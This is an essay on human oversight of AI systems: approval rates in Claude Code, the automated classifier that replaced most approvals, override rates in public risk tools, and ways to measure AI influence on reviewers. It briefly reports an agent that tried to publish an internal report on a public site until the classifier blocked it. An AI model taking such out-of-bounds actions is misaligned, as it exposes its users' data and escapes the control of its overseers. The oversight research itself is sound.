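AI agents request many small approvals because a single task can involve hundreds of actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked the user before every file change and command. In theory, the user could stop any of them.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, which would partly explain the high rate. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work, so they evidently do object when a request covers a meaningful piece of work. Plans may also draw more objections because there are several reasonable ways to do a job, whereas a command to list the files in a folder leaves little to disagree with.

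Many users let the system run at least some commands without asking them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows certain commands in advance. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

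A single click on "don't ask again" can grant more authority than hundreds of individual approvals, because the rule it creates stays in force for later tasks. The user probably has the current task in mind when creating the rule, but it also applies to later tasks where they would have wanted to look at the command.

Users also let an agent run with full automatic approval more often as they gain experience with it, starting from about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026. Growing trust is one explanation. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by the Greek Courier, offers another. Manual approval was the default, so some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start and only later found the setting.

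Anthropic has since replaced most of these approvals with an automated check. A model called a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, manual approval returns. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

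To compare this check with human approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

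The classifier also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share of dangerous commands of this kind that were stopped by less than one percentage point.

The testers weren't working on their own code, and approving the command caused no damage. A developer with a real database to lose might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its data from real use also favour the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people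 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The company introduced the automated check by changing a default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans started in automatic mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. Users received a notice and could switch back. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. For users who did nothing, the change itself went ahead because nobody objected.

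### Where companies move their approvals

When AI produces work faster than people can approve it, a company can add reviewers, accept a queue or let more work through without review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on 300 million work events from 718 firms and found that coding agents created a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so human review in these firms was clearly more than a formality. It also limited how much of the extra coding turned into finished software, which gives managers a reason to reduce review.

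The same pressure exists at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead of reading everything, many employees build tools to monitor the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. Managers can measure those delays much more easily than they can count the mistakes that approvals prevent, so a dashboard will tend to make approvals look worse than they are.

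Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes how other businesses are adapting, based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) summarises two forms of reorganisation from the study. Some companies moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. Others broadened jobs so that one person could be responsible for a whole workflow.

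These changes probably have different effects on approval. Moving staff into code review puts more people between the AI's output and its use. Giving one person the whole workflow removes handoffs, where a colleague often sees the work for the first time. If a salesperson used to send a quote to finance and now prepares and issues it with an agent, the company may have lost a check that nobody had listed as one. Handoffs aren't always good checks, though. Holmström warns that people later in a process tend to assume someone earlier has verified the work.

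The researchers chose the companies for variety, and all of them were Anthropic's customers, so the interviews can't show how common either arrangement is. Individual employees also set their own limits on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses it for all his own coding. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns it off and reads each item before it goes out.

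### An invoice agent with a rising limit

Organisations often use value limits to decide which cases a person must review, but the effect of these limits can be hard to judge. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month, worth £2 million in total. An AI agent matches each invoice to an order and prepares the payment, and an accounts employee approves it. The company then lets the agent pay invoices of up to £500 without approval. After three months without complaints, it raises the limit to £2,000, and later to £10,000.

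| Automatic limit | Invoices paid without a person | Share of invoices | Money paid without a person | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | £0 | 0% |
| £500 | 600 | 60% | £120,000 | 6% |
| £2,000 | 850 | 85% | £380,000 | 19% |
| £10,000 | 970 | 97% | £900,000 | 45% |

The original limit seems reasonable because it removes 60% of the approvals and lets only 6% of the money through without human review. The last increase removes only 120 approvals a month but lets another £520,000 through unreviewed. That is about £4,300 for each approval removed, compared with £200 under the original limit. A manager who looks only at the employee's workload would see the last increase as the smallest of the three changes, although it removes human review from the most money.

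The company could also describe the final arrangement accurately in two ways. It could tell an auditor that a person approves 55% of the money it pays out, or tell its staff that the agent handles 97% of the invoices.

Three months without complaints is little evidence that the company didn't overpay, because a supplier will complain about a missing payment but may keep quiet about a duplicate one. Nobody checked the 1,800 small invoices. If someone had checked them all and found no errors, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.17% (3/1,800).

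Even a full check would have covered only invoices of up to £500. Larger invoices are more likely to involve staged deliveries, negotiated discounts or disputed work, and the agent may handle these less well. Holmström warns that success at one task is weak evidence about a neighbouring one. If the agent made mistakes on 3% of invoices between £2,000 and £10,000, it would mishandle three or four a month, worth about £16,000 in total. Before raising the limit, the company could measure the agent's error rate on these invoices by having the employee keep approving them for a while and record the corrections.

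The employee also loses context as the limit rises. Someone who approves all 1,000 invoices might notice that two suppliers share a bank account, or that the same repair appears twice under different descriptions. Someone who sees only the 30 largest has little chance of noticing either.

A higher limit also makes it easier for a dishonest supplier to avoid the employee's review. Under the original limit, the supplier needed 36 invoices of £500 to collect £18,000 without a person seeing them. With the limit at £10,000, two invoices of £9,000 are enough. A monthly cap on what the agent can pay any one supplier would make this harder, whatever the limit on a single invoice.

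## Why human reviewers let most AI output stand

Human reviewers can receive every case and still change almost none of the AI's outputs. The *override rate* is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. Officials and researchers have reported override rates of about 1% to 5% for two European public systems, one used in job centres and the other in prisons.

### Override rates in public systems

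From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. According to *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, the software scored 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight came from registration and the rest from an interview in which a clerk matched the person's answers to fixed options. About two thirds of people went into the second group, which received most of the help, and about 30% into the third, which received very little. Clerks could refuse the software's result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

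Clerks had reasons other than agreement to accept a result. Most lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The 44% is weak evidence of disagreement, because a clerk might call a score useless if it only confirmed what the interview had already shown. The 80% is harder to reconcile with clerks being content with 99 results out of 100.

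The rate may also miss some of the clerks' influence. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that clerks sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. If a clerk did this by choosing different interview answers, the recommendation would be recorded as accepted. Practice also differed between offices, and in many the computer effectively decided. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee it. Earlier research had focused on the limits of people's attention and reasoning.

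Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data the system could use. The government then abolished the system. The ruling didn't depend on whether the clerks' review was genuine.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm themselves or be violent in prison. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview each inmate every six months and enter their findings, and the software returns a low, medium or high risk. About 100 "validators" then decide whether that level fits the inmate. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' rating matched the software's in at least 95% of cases. El País (2021) reports Camps as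 saying that staff change the rating in 1% of cases.

The two figures are compatible, but the first allows five times as many overrides as the second. Neither comes with published data. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) quotes Gemma Galdon Clavell, head of the auditing firm Eticas, as saying that nobody measures how staff handle the tool's suggestions.

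Some of the agreement probably comes from the tool's influence. *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a profile from the Catalan research institution ICREA, summarises the computer scientist's findings on RisCanvi. The tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. Staff who rated inmates on their own would therefore presumably choose a higher risk level fairly often. If they keep the software's level 95% to 99% of the time, the software is probably influencing their judgement. This need not make the ratings worse, since staff who follow an equally accurate tool lose no accuracy on average and treat inmates more consistently.

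It is also hard to say which ratings the validators should have changed. In a 2014 official study, the tool had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the inmates who reoffended, and a low rating to 57% of those who didn't. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the inmates with a medium or high rating did not reoffend. (AlgorithmWatch and El País both describe the 77% as the share of higher-risk inmates who reoffended, which would contradict the 82%.) These figures imply that about 11% of the inmates reoffended overall, with a rate of 18% among those rated medium or high and about 5% among those rated low. A validator who keeps a high rating for someone who never reoffends hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the rating indicates a raised risk that usually doesn't materialise.

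Two audits of RisCanvi appeared in 2024. According to Desmarais, Eticas used data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015 and found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability. Dribia, a Spanish firm with access to government data from 2015 to 2020, found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, but recommended that the government replace or at least evaluate the models. The justice department told the Catalan newspaper Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found the tool's predictive capacity robust.

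Even a successful override may not end a score's influence. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of multiple cases in which prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and justified the change, but prosecutors then cited the original score to oppose the inmate's release. These cases would count as successful human corrections in an override rate.

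Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, which scores 35 factors to assess the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Desmarais cites a New York Times investigation of the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband murdered her after the tool rated her risk as low. When an officer leaves a rating like that unchanged, a count of overrides does not distinguish it from a correct rating that the officer carefully confirmed.

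A little algebra shows how much a low override rate leaves open. Let q be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and f the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake. The override rate is then

qh + (1 − q)f.

Suppose reviewers override 10 cases in 1,000. The system might have made 10 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all, or it might have made 200 and they caught only 10. The reviewers might also have picked the 10 cases at random. To tell these situations apart, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong, for example because an auditor planted the errors.

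### The cost of checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. The worker chooses whichever option gives the best return on effort.

Let p_w be the worker's chance of doing the task correctly and p_a the AI's chance. If the worker puts effort s into checking, they detect an AI error with probability φ(s) and then redo the task themselves. A delegated task therefore succeeds with probability

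p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

Checking is worthwhile for the worker if the value of the errors it corrects exceeds the effort. With b as the worker's benefit from success, ℓ as the loss from failure, C_w as the cost of doing the task by hand and C_v(s) as the cost of checking, the net gain from checking is

(1 − p_a)[(b + ℓ)p_w − C_w]φ(s) − C_v(s).

The factor (1 − p_a) shrinks as the AI improves, so checking brings less benefit, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The worker will also check less than the employer would like if a mistake harms the employer a great deal but barely affects the worker.

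The numbers in Huang and colleagues' illustrations show why behaviour can change abruptly. The worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, it is worth 3.5 on average (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1), while delegating without checking is worth 3.1. The worker will therefore delegate only if checking adds more than 0.4 to the value of delegating.

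In the model, the parameter α represents an employee's checking ability, meaning how many errors a given effort reveals. At α = 0.35, checking adds at most 0.39, so the employee does the task by hand. At α = 0.36, checking adds 0.42, so the employee delegates it. Employees in the basic model delegate either all their tasks or none, because each additional task delegated changes the payoff by the same amount. A small difference in checking ability can therefore determine whether an employee delegates everything or nothing.

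The employee who delegates finds about 35% of the AI's errors, and their tasks succeed 74.3% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would achieve by hand. The employee is still better off because checking takes less effort than doing the work. The employer, who in this example cares more about failures and less about effort, is slightly worse off.

The loss is larger for someone who finds the task harder. If working by hand takes 2.5 units of effort instead of 1, it is worth only 2.0, and delegating without checking is clearly better at 3.1. This employee checks only if α is above about 0.18. Below that level, even the first few minutes of checking aren't worth the effort, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

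A better AI system can also reduce the quality of the work. Suppose the employee who needs 1 unit of effort can't spot the AI's errors at all. If the AI is right 67% of the time, the employee still prefers to work by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 68%, the employee delegates everything and the success rate falls to 68%, though an employer who tested only the AI would record an improvement.

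Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 sets of chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of the 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. The AI's help cut the clinician's average time per case by about a third. The pattern matches the model's trade-off between effort and accuracy, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model rather than as a test of it.

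In the model's basic form, the worker has no psychological bias and knows exactly how accurate the AI is, yet still checks poorly. In an extension where the worker overestimates the AI, excessive delegation becomes more common. Automation bias therefore makes the problem worse, but training people to be less biased wouldn't remove it if checking still took more effort than it was worth to them.

Polish clerks couldn't opt out of the score, so only the part of the model about whether to check applies to them. Their stated reasons fit it well. Lack of time made checking harder, and fear of a supervisor's reaction reduced what they stood to gain from finding a mistake.

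### The "AI employee" experiment

The way an employer describes an AI system may also affect how carefully people check it. Some companies now give AI agents job titles and list them on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, 23% of whom said their employer did this. The researchers then tested whether the label "AI employee" changed how managers reviewed a document.

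Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budget reports. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but the stated author varied at random between an AI tool that the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 and a human employee called Alex. Of the 1,261 managers surveyed, 857 took part in the experiment. The analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check, and the error scores cover the 713 who submitted their corrections.

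Across all the managers, the label "AI employee" had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers then split the managers by whether their employers already listed AI agents on a chart.

| Outcome | Agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Agents on the chart: change with "AI employee" | No agents on the chart: "AI tool" | No agents on the chart: change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
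| Planted errors caught | 37% | −7 points | 42% | +2 points |
| Overall accuracy score | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | +22 points | 45% | −3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 51% | −9 points | 62% | +1 point |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | 12% | +2 points |

The accuracy score, F1, combines the share of planted errors a manager caught with the share of flagged items that were errors. The 16% reduction in error detection that Wiles and colleagues report is a fall in this score from 0.44 to about 0.37. The label "human employee" produced no similar fall, so the word "employee" alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

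Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers check a tool's output as if it were their own work, but treat an employee's output as someone else's responsibility. The shift in assigned responsibility fits this explanation. But an employer can't discipline an AI system, so responsibility that a manager assigns to it may end up with nobody.

The subgroup result deserves some caution. If 23% of the 713 managers came from companies with agents on the chart, only about 55 managers from those companies saw each label. The label's effect on accuracy differed between the two kinds of company by 0.084, with a standard error of 0.039, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.16. The analysis also covers many outcomes, which raises the chance that some differences look significant by luck. The result for requests for another review is stronger, because that difference is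 almost three times its standard error.

The companies also chose whether to put agents on a chart, and those that did were larger and more enthusiastic about AI. The researchers found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but they can't rule out a difference they didn't measure.

Another possible explanation is that managers checked ALEX-3 less closely because it seemed more established than the AI tool, which would be reasonable whatever its title. In the finance version, managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. The human employee had also been on the team for six months without a similar drop in checking, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the human was a recent hire, and managers may judge a person's track record differently from a system's.

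The extra requests for review may have been sensible. When asking was free, 98% of managers who had seen the "AI tool" label asked for another review, so we can learn little from those requests. In the main measure, managers earned money for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money for asking if they had caught most of them. Managers in companies with agents on the chart became more likely to make the choice that the payment rule rewarded. They found fewer errors, but many seem to have realised that their own review wasn't enough. A company with a capable second reviewer could catch some of the errors they missed, but not if every manager passes the file along.

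The experiment's less dramatic figures may matter more for ordinary workplaces. Even when managers believed they had used an AI tool themselves, they caught only 41% of the planted errors on average. The time limit probably explains part of this, since some managers may not have reached every document. But they were experienced and were reviewing familiar kinds of document, and they knew that review was their task.

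The paper is a preliminary draft from March 2026, and its estimates may change. The evidence that a job title weakens checking is suggestive and applies only to companies that already treat AI agents as part of the organisation.

### Loss of skill

The managers in that experiment reviewed documents for 20 minutes, so the results can't show what happens to reviewers over years. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the human operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but must still step in when the machine fails. The remaining failures are also likely to be the unusual ones, for which practice matters most.

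As an AI system becomes more accurate, its reviewer gets less practice at finding mistakes and may get steadily worse at it, even while doing exactly what the job requires. If a reviewer checks 50 cases a day and the system is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer sees a mistake about every two days. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer sees one about every four working weeks.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It points out that the user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while also following the agent's plan, judging each action and anticipating what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, messages and tool calls faster than most people can read them, so users cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if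 it passes the automated tests.

These shortcuts are usually sensible, but they reduce the programmer's contact with the code, which makes even simple faults harder to find later. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts can rely too heavily on AI when a task lies just outside their field, such as when a programmer uses an agent to work in an unfamiliar language.

People who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that their experienced colleagues are losing. A junior credit officer used to learn what an odd set of accounts looked like by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. An officer who has worked from AI summaries since their first day may know how to question a summary but have little sense of when to do so.

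Skill loss and fatigue both lead to fewer overrides, but they are different problems. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often after 50 or more requests than at the start of a session. Because the decline happened within hours, the testers had probably grown tired or used to clicking "approve" rather than forgotten how to recognise a dangerous command. A break might restore their attention, but it wouldn't help reviewers who lack practice.

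Evidence that people get worse at overseeing AI over the long term is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper that draws on research from several fields, including early findings on brain activity in people who write essays with language models. Studies of that kind measure what happens while someone uses AI, so they can't establish that a caseworker who reviews AI drafts for three years will miss more errors at the end than at the beginning. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) classified risks from AI agents at work and placed 1,420 scenarios, or 17% of its collection, in a category where workers stop questioning, checking or independently judging what an agent produces. That count shows how prominent the concern is in the collection, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

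If skills do decline, Huang and colleagues' model suggests that the decline could reinforce itself. The model covers a single task and doesn't include learning, but it is simple to extend. As the worker's checking ability (α) falls, checking becomes less worthwhile, so the worker checks less and loses more practice. Once α is too low for checking to be worthwhile, a rational worker stops. The employer would then have to rebuild the skill or change the incentives to restore the habit.

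Poor oversight could also make the AI system worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train models on the responses of the people overseeing them. If a tired reviewer approves a flawed plan and the developer treats that approval as a sign of quality, the next version may produce more plans like it, which the reviewer would then have to catch.

### Reviewers who did catch errors

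Human review sometimes works well, and one of the best examples is a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible child maltreatment the county should investigate. A statistical tool gave staff a risk score for each report, but a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

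Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't catch every wrong score, but their overrides were concentrated where the tool had failed. This pattern is much better evidence of useful review than a high override rate would be.

The study's scoring errors came from an accident, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that also affected staff. "Wrong" here means the score differed from what the tool would have produced with correct inputs, and a correctly calculated score can still misjudge a family. Staff who noticed faulty calculations might be less likely to notice errors from a consistently biased model, because its scores would look normal.

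Foss names three conditions for human oversight of AI: expertise, independence and effective authority. The hotline staff met all three to a useful degree. Screening reports was their daily work, and many had presumably done it before the tool arrived. They could form a view without relying on the score, using what the caller told them and the county's records about the family. Overrides took extra effort, but supervisors could and did approve them.

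The Polish clerks also had information of their own, because they interviewed each unemployed person, but they lacked the time to use it and the confidence that their managers would support them. They had no clear standard for a correct result either. The law required job centres to match help to people's needs without specifying how to measure those needs, and the ministry had adjusted the scoring so that roughly fixed shares of people fell into each group. A hotline worker could see that a low score didn't fit a family with a long record of serious reports, but a Polish clerk who thought someone belonged in a different group had no comparable way to show that the software was wrong.

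Most of the analysts in the Anthropic trial had expertise and full authority over their analysis, but the agent usually stated its preference before they had formed their own. RisCanvi's validators also have expertise and can change a rating, but that power has less effect if a prosecutor can bring back the rating they rejected.

The hotline result also depends on the timing of the study. The tool was fairly new, and some of its users had learned to judge reports without a score. As they leave, the county will rely on staff who have always worked with the score, and researchers would need to test again whether those staff notice when it is wrong.

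## How to measure the influence an AI system exercises

The researchers in Allegheny County learned how staff treated wrong risk scores only because a technical fault had produced some. An organisation can set up similar comparisons on purpose. The table lists six, each suited to a different part of a workflow.

| Measure | What the organisation compares | Data it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
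| Randomised lean | Decisions when the system favours A and when it favours B | A random assignment for each case, and the decision | Chance sets the recommendation on some cases |
| Blind parallel review | Decisions made with and without the AI output | The hidden output, and the decision | Reviewers lose the system's help, or two people do the same case |
| Planted errors | Errors inserted and errors caught | A list of the planted errors | Staff time, and the risk that an error escapes |
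| Sample of screened-out cases | The system's rejections and a person's view of them | Every rejected file | Reading files that mostly deserved rejection |
| Cut-off comparison | Cases just above and just below a cut-off | Every past score, and the cut-off at the time | An analyst's time |
| Weight on advice | A person's estimate before and after seeing the system's | The person's first estimate | An extra step in each case |

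### Randomised lean

Suppose a system can favour option A or option B, and a coin flip decides which it favours on each case. Its influence is

P(A | system favours A) − P(A | system favours B).

An AI system's influence is the difference between how often reviewers choose A when the system recommends A and how often they choose A when it recommends the alternative. The difference is zero if reviewers ignore the system and 1, or 100 percentage points, if they always follow it. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this difference the flip rate, and it was 72 points in the Anthropic trial.

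The follow rate, which is the share of decisions that match the system's preference, is easier to picture. If the system favours each option half the time, the follow rate is

½(1 + influence),

so an influence of 72 points means a follow rate of 86%. Without the equal split, a follow rate can mislead badly. If a system recommends approval on 90% of loans, and an officer who never looks at it also approves 90%, the two will agree on about 82% of files by chance (0.9² + 0.1²).

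The method also works when the decision is an amount. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to spread a hypothetical pension balance across eleven products. Each then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, aggressive or conservative, and could revise their own. The researchers placed every final portfolio on a line from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1). The two groups' average positions differed by 0.37, which is 37% of the difference between the recommendations. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk, but their return relative to that risk did not detectably change. The experiment took place in spring 2024, and people may respond differently to today's models.

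Influence measured this way is a net figure, so people who defy the system cancel out some of those who follow it. It also leaves out the influence of anything the two versions of the system have in common. Both versions of the agent in the Anthropic trial offered the same two measures of productivity, so the flip rate can't show whether analysts would otherwise have thought of a third.

Small influences take many cases to detect. If decisions split about evenly between A and B, an organisation needs roughly 400 cases in which the AI system's output favours A and another 400 in which it favours B to have an 80% chance of detecting an influence of 10 percentage points.

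Randomising an AI system's output is easiest to justify on closed cases, where staff repeat decisions that no longer affect anyone. On live cases, it seems acceptable if experts consider both options reasonable, the reviewer can see the whole file and someone can reverse the decision. For example, recruitment software could randomly choose which of two equally scored candidates to list first. A hospital shouldn't tell an agent to argue for a treatment its doctors think is worse. Even if a doctor has to approve the prescription, nobody knows how often doctors would catch the bad advice, which is why the test is needed.

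### Blind parallel review

An organisation can also leave the recommendation alone and hide it on a random sample of cases. The system still produces an output for every case, so the organisation can calculate

influence = agreement when shown − agreement when hidden.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measured how a risk assessment tool influenced judges in live bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge there must either release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomised which hearings came with the tool's output. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes this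 as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 hearings) | Recommendation shown (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The tool's influence was 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true figure plausibly lies between about 2 and 10. A court that knew only the 75.5% agreement rate would greatly overestimate the tool's influence, because the judge's decisions matched most recommendations even when the judge hadn't seen them. A court that compared its total use of cash bail before and after adopting the tool would probably have found no effect. The recommendations affected which people had to pay bail more than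 they affected the number who had to pay. They didn't make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate.

The figure from the Anthropic trial to compare with these 5.6 points is 36 points, not 72. A preference set by a coin flip would match an analyst's choice half the time even if the analyst never saw it, so the agent raised agreement from 50% to 86%.

When agreement is already high, the change in disagreement is more informative than the change in agreement. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in office work, had people check the rulings of AI judges. Their own verdicts matched 93.1% of the rulings before they saw them and 96.3% afterwards, so disagreement fell by almost half, from 6.9% to 3.7%. Some of those changes were probably improvements, since two people working blind also disagreed on about one check in ten.

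The same person can review a case with and without the AI system's output. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied a company's review of AI-generated video adverts, in which AI judges flag possible faults and a reviewer accepts or rejects each flag. One reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the flags visible, and in 19% of the same scenes two weeks later without them.

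Fading attention explains part of that gap. Without the flags, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the flags, the rate stayed between 50% and 61%. But even in the first 20 adverts, the reviewer marked far fewer scenes without the flags than with them.

The gap doesn't show which set of marks was better, so an organisation that wants to know whether the influence is helpful also needs independent evidence of the right answer. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI judge's product flags, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The reviewed adverts probably contained more faults than that set, so Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

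Blind review can be cheap. At $20 an hour, the median review without flags cost about $1, so one person could re-review 60 adverts for around $60. In a hospital or a court, hiding useful advice could do harm that far outweighs the cost of the reviewer's time.

Counting agreement also misses people who use advice without following it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They hid the AI's advice on one random case per physician. Physicians chose the plan the AI recommended 26.8% of the time when they saw it and 8.0% when they didn't, an influence of about 19 percentage points.

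Another third of the choices were one step away from the recommended plan on a grid of fluid and drug options. That share was the same overall with and without the advice, but it fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, though the rise could be chance (p = 0.09). Physicians seem to have adjusted weak recommendations into better ones. They chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. A simple follow rate would have missed much of the advice's influence, including the most useful part.

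Comparing reviewers' decisions with and without an AI recommendation measures only the influence of that recommendation. If reviewers read an AI-written summary in both cases, the comparison misses the summary's influence. Staff who have used a system for years may also have learned to decide as it does, in which case their decisions with the recommendation hidden don't show what they would have decided if they had never used the system.

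### Planted errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by inserting some and counting how many they find. If they catch 12 of 40, the detection rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. Catching 48 of 160 would give the same rate and narrow the interval to about 23% to 38%.

A detection rate also makes the override rate much easier to interpret. With r as the override rate, and h and f as the shares of wrong and correct outputs that reviewers override, the share of outputs that are wrong is

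q = (r − f) / (h − f).

Suppose reviewers override 5% of all outputs, catch 30% of planted errors and reject 2% of outputs known to be correct. The system is wrong on about 11% of cases (0.03/0.28), and about 7.5% of all cases still contain an error after review. These estimates are rough, because moving the detection rate across its interval, from 18% to 45%, changes the system's estimated error rate from 19% to 7%.

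The calculation needs the correct outputs as well as the planted errors, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Recent tests of AI reviewers show that detection depends on the type of error, though people's detection rates may differ. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into research papers in astrophysics and machine learning, and almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A bank that plants only wrong figures in its loan summaries could therefore overestimate how many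 errors its staff catch.

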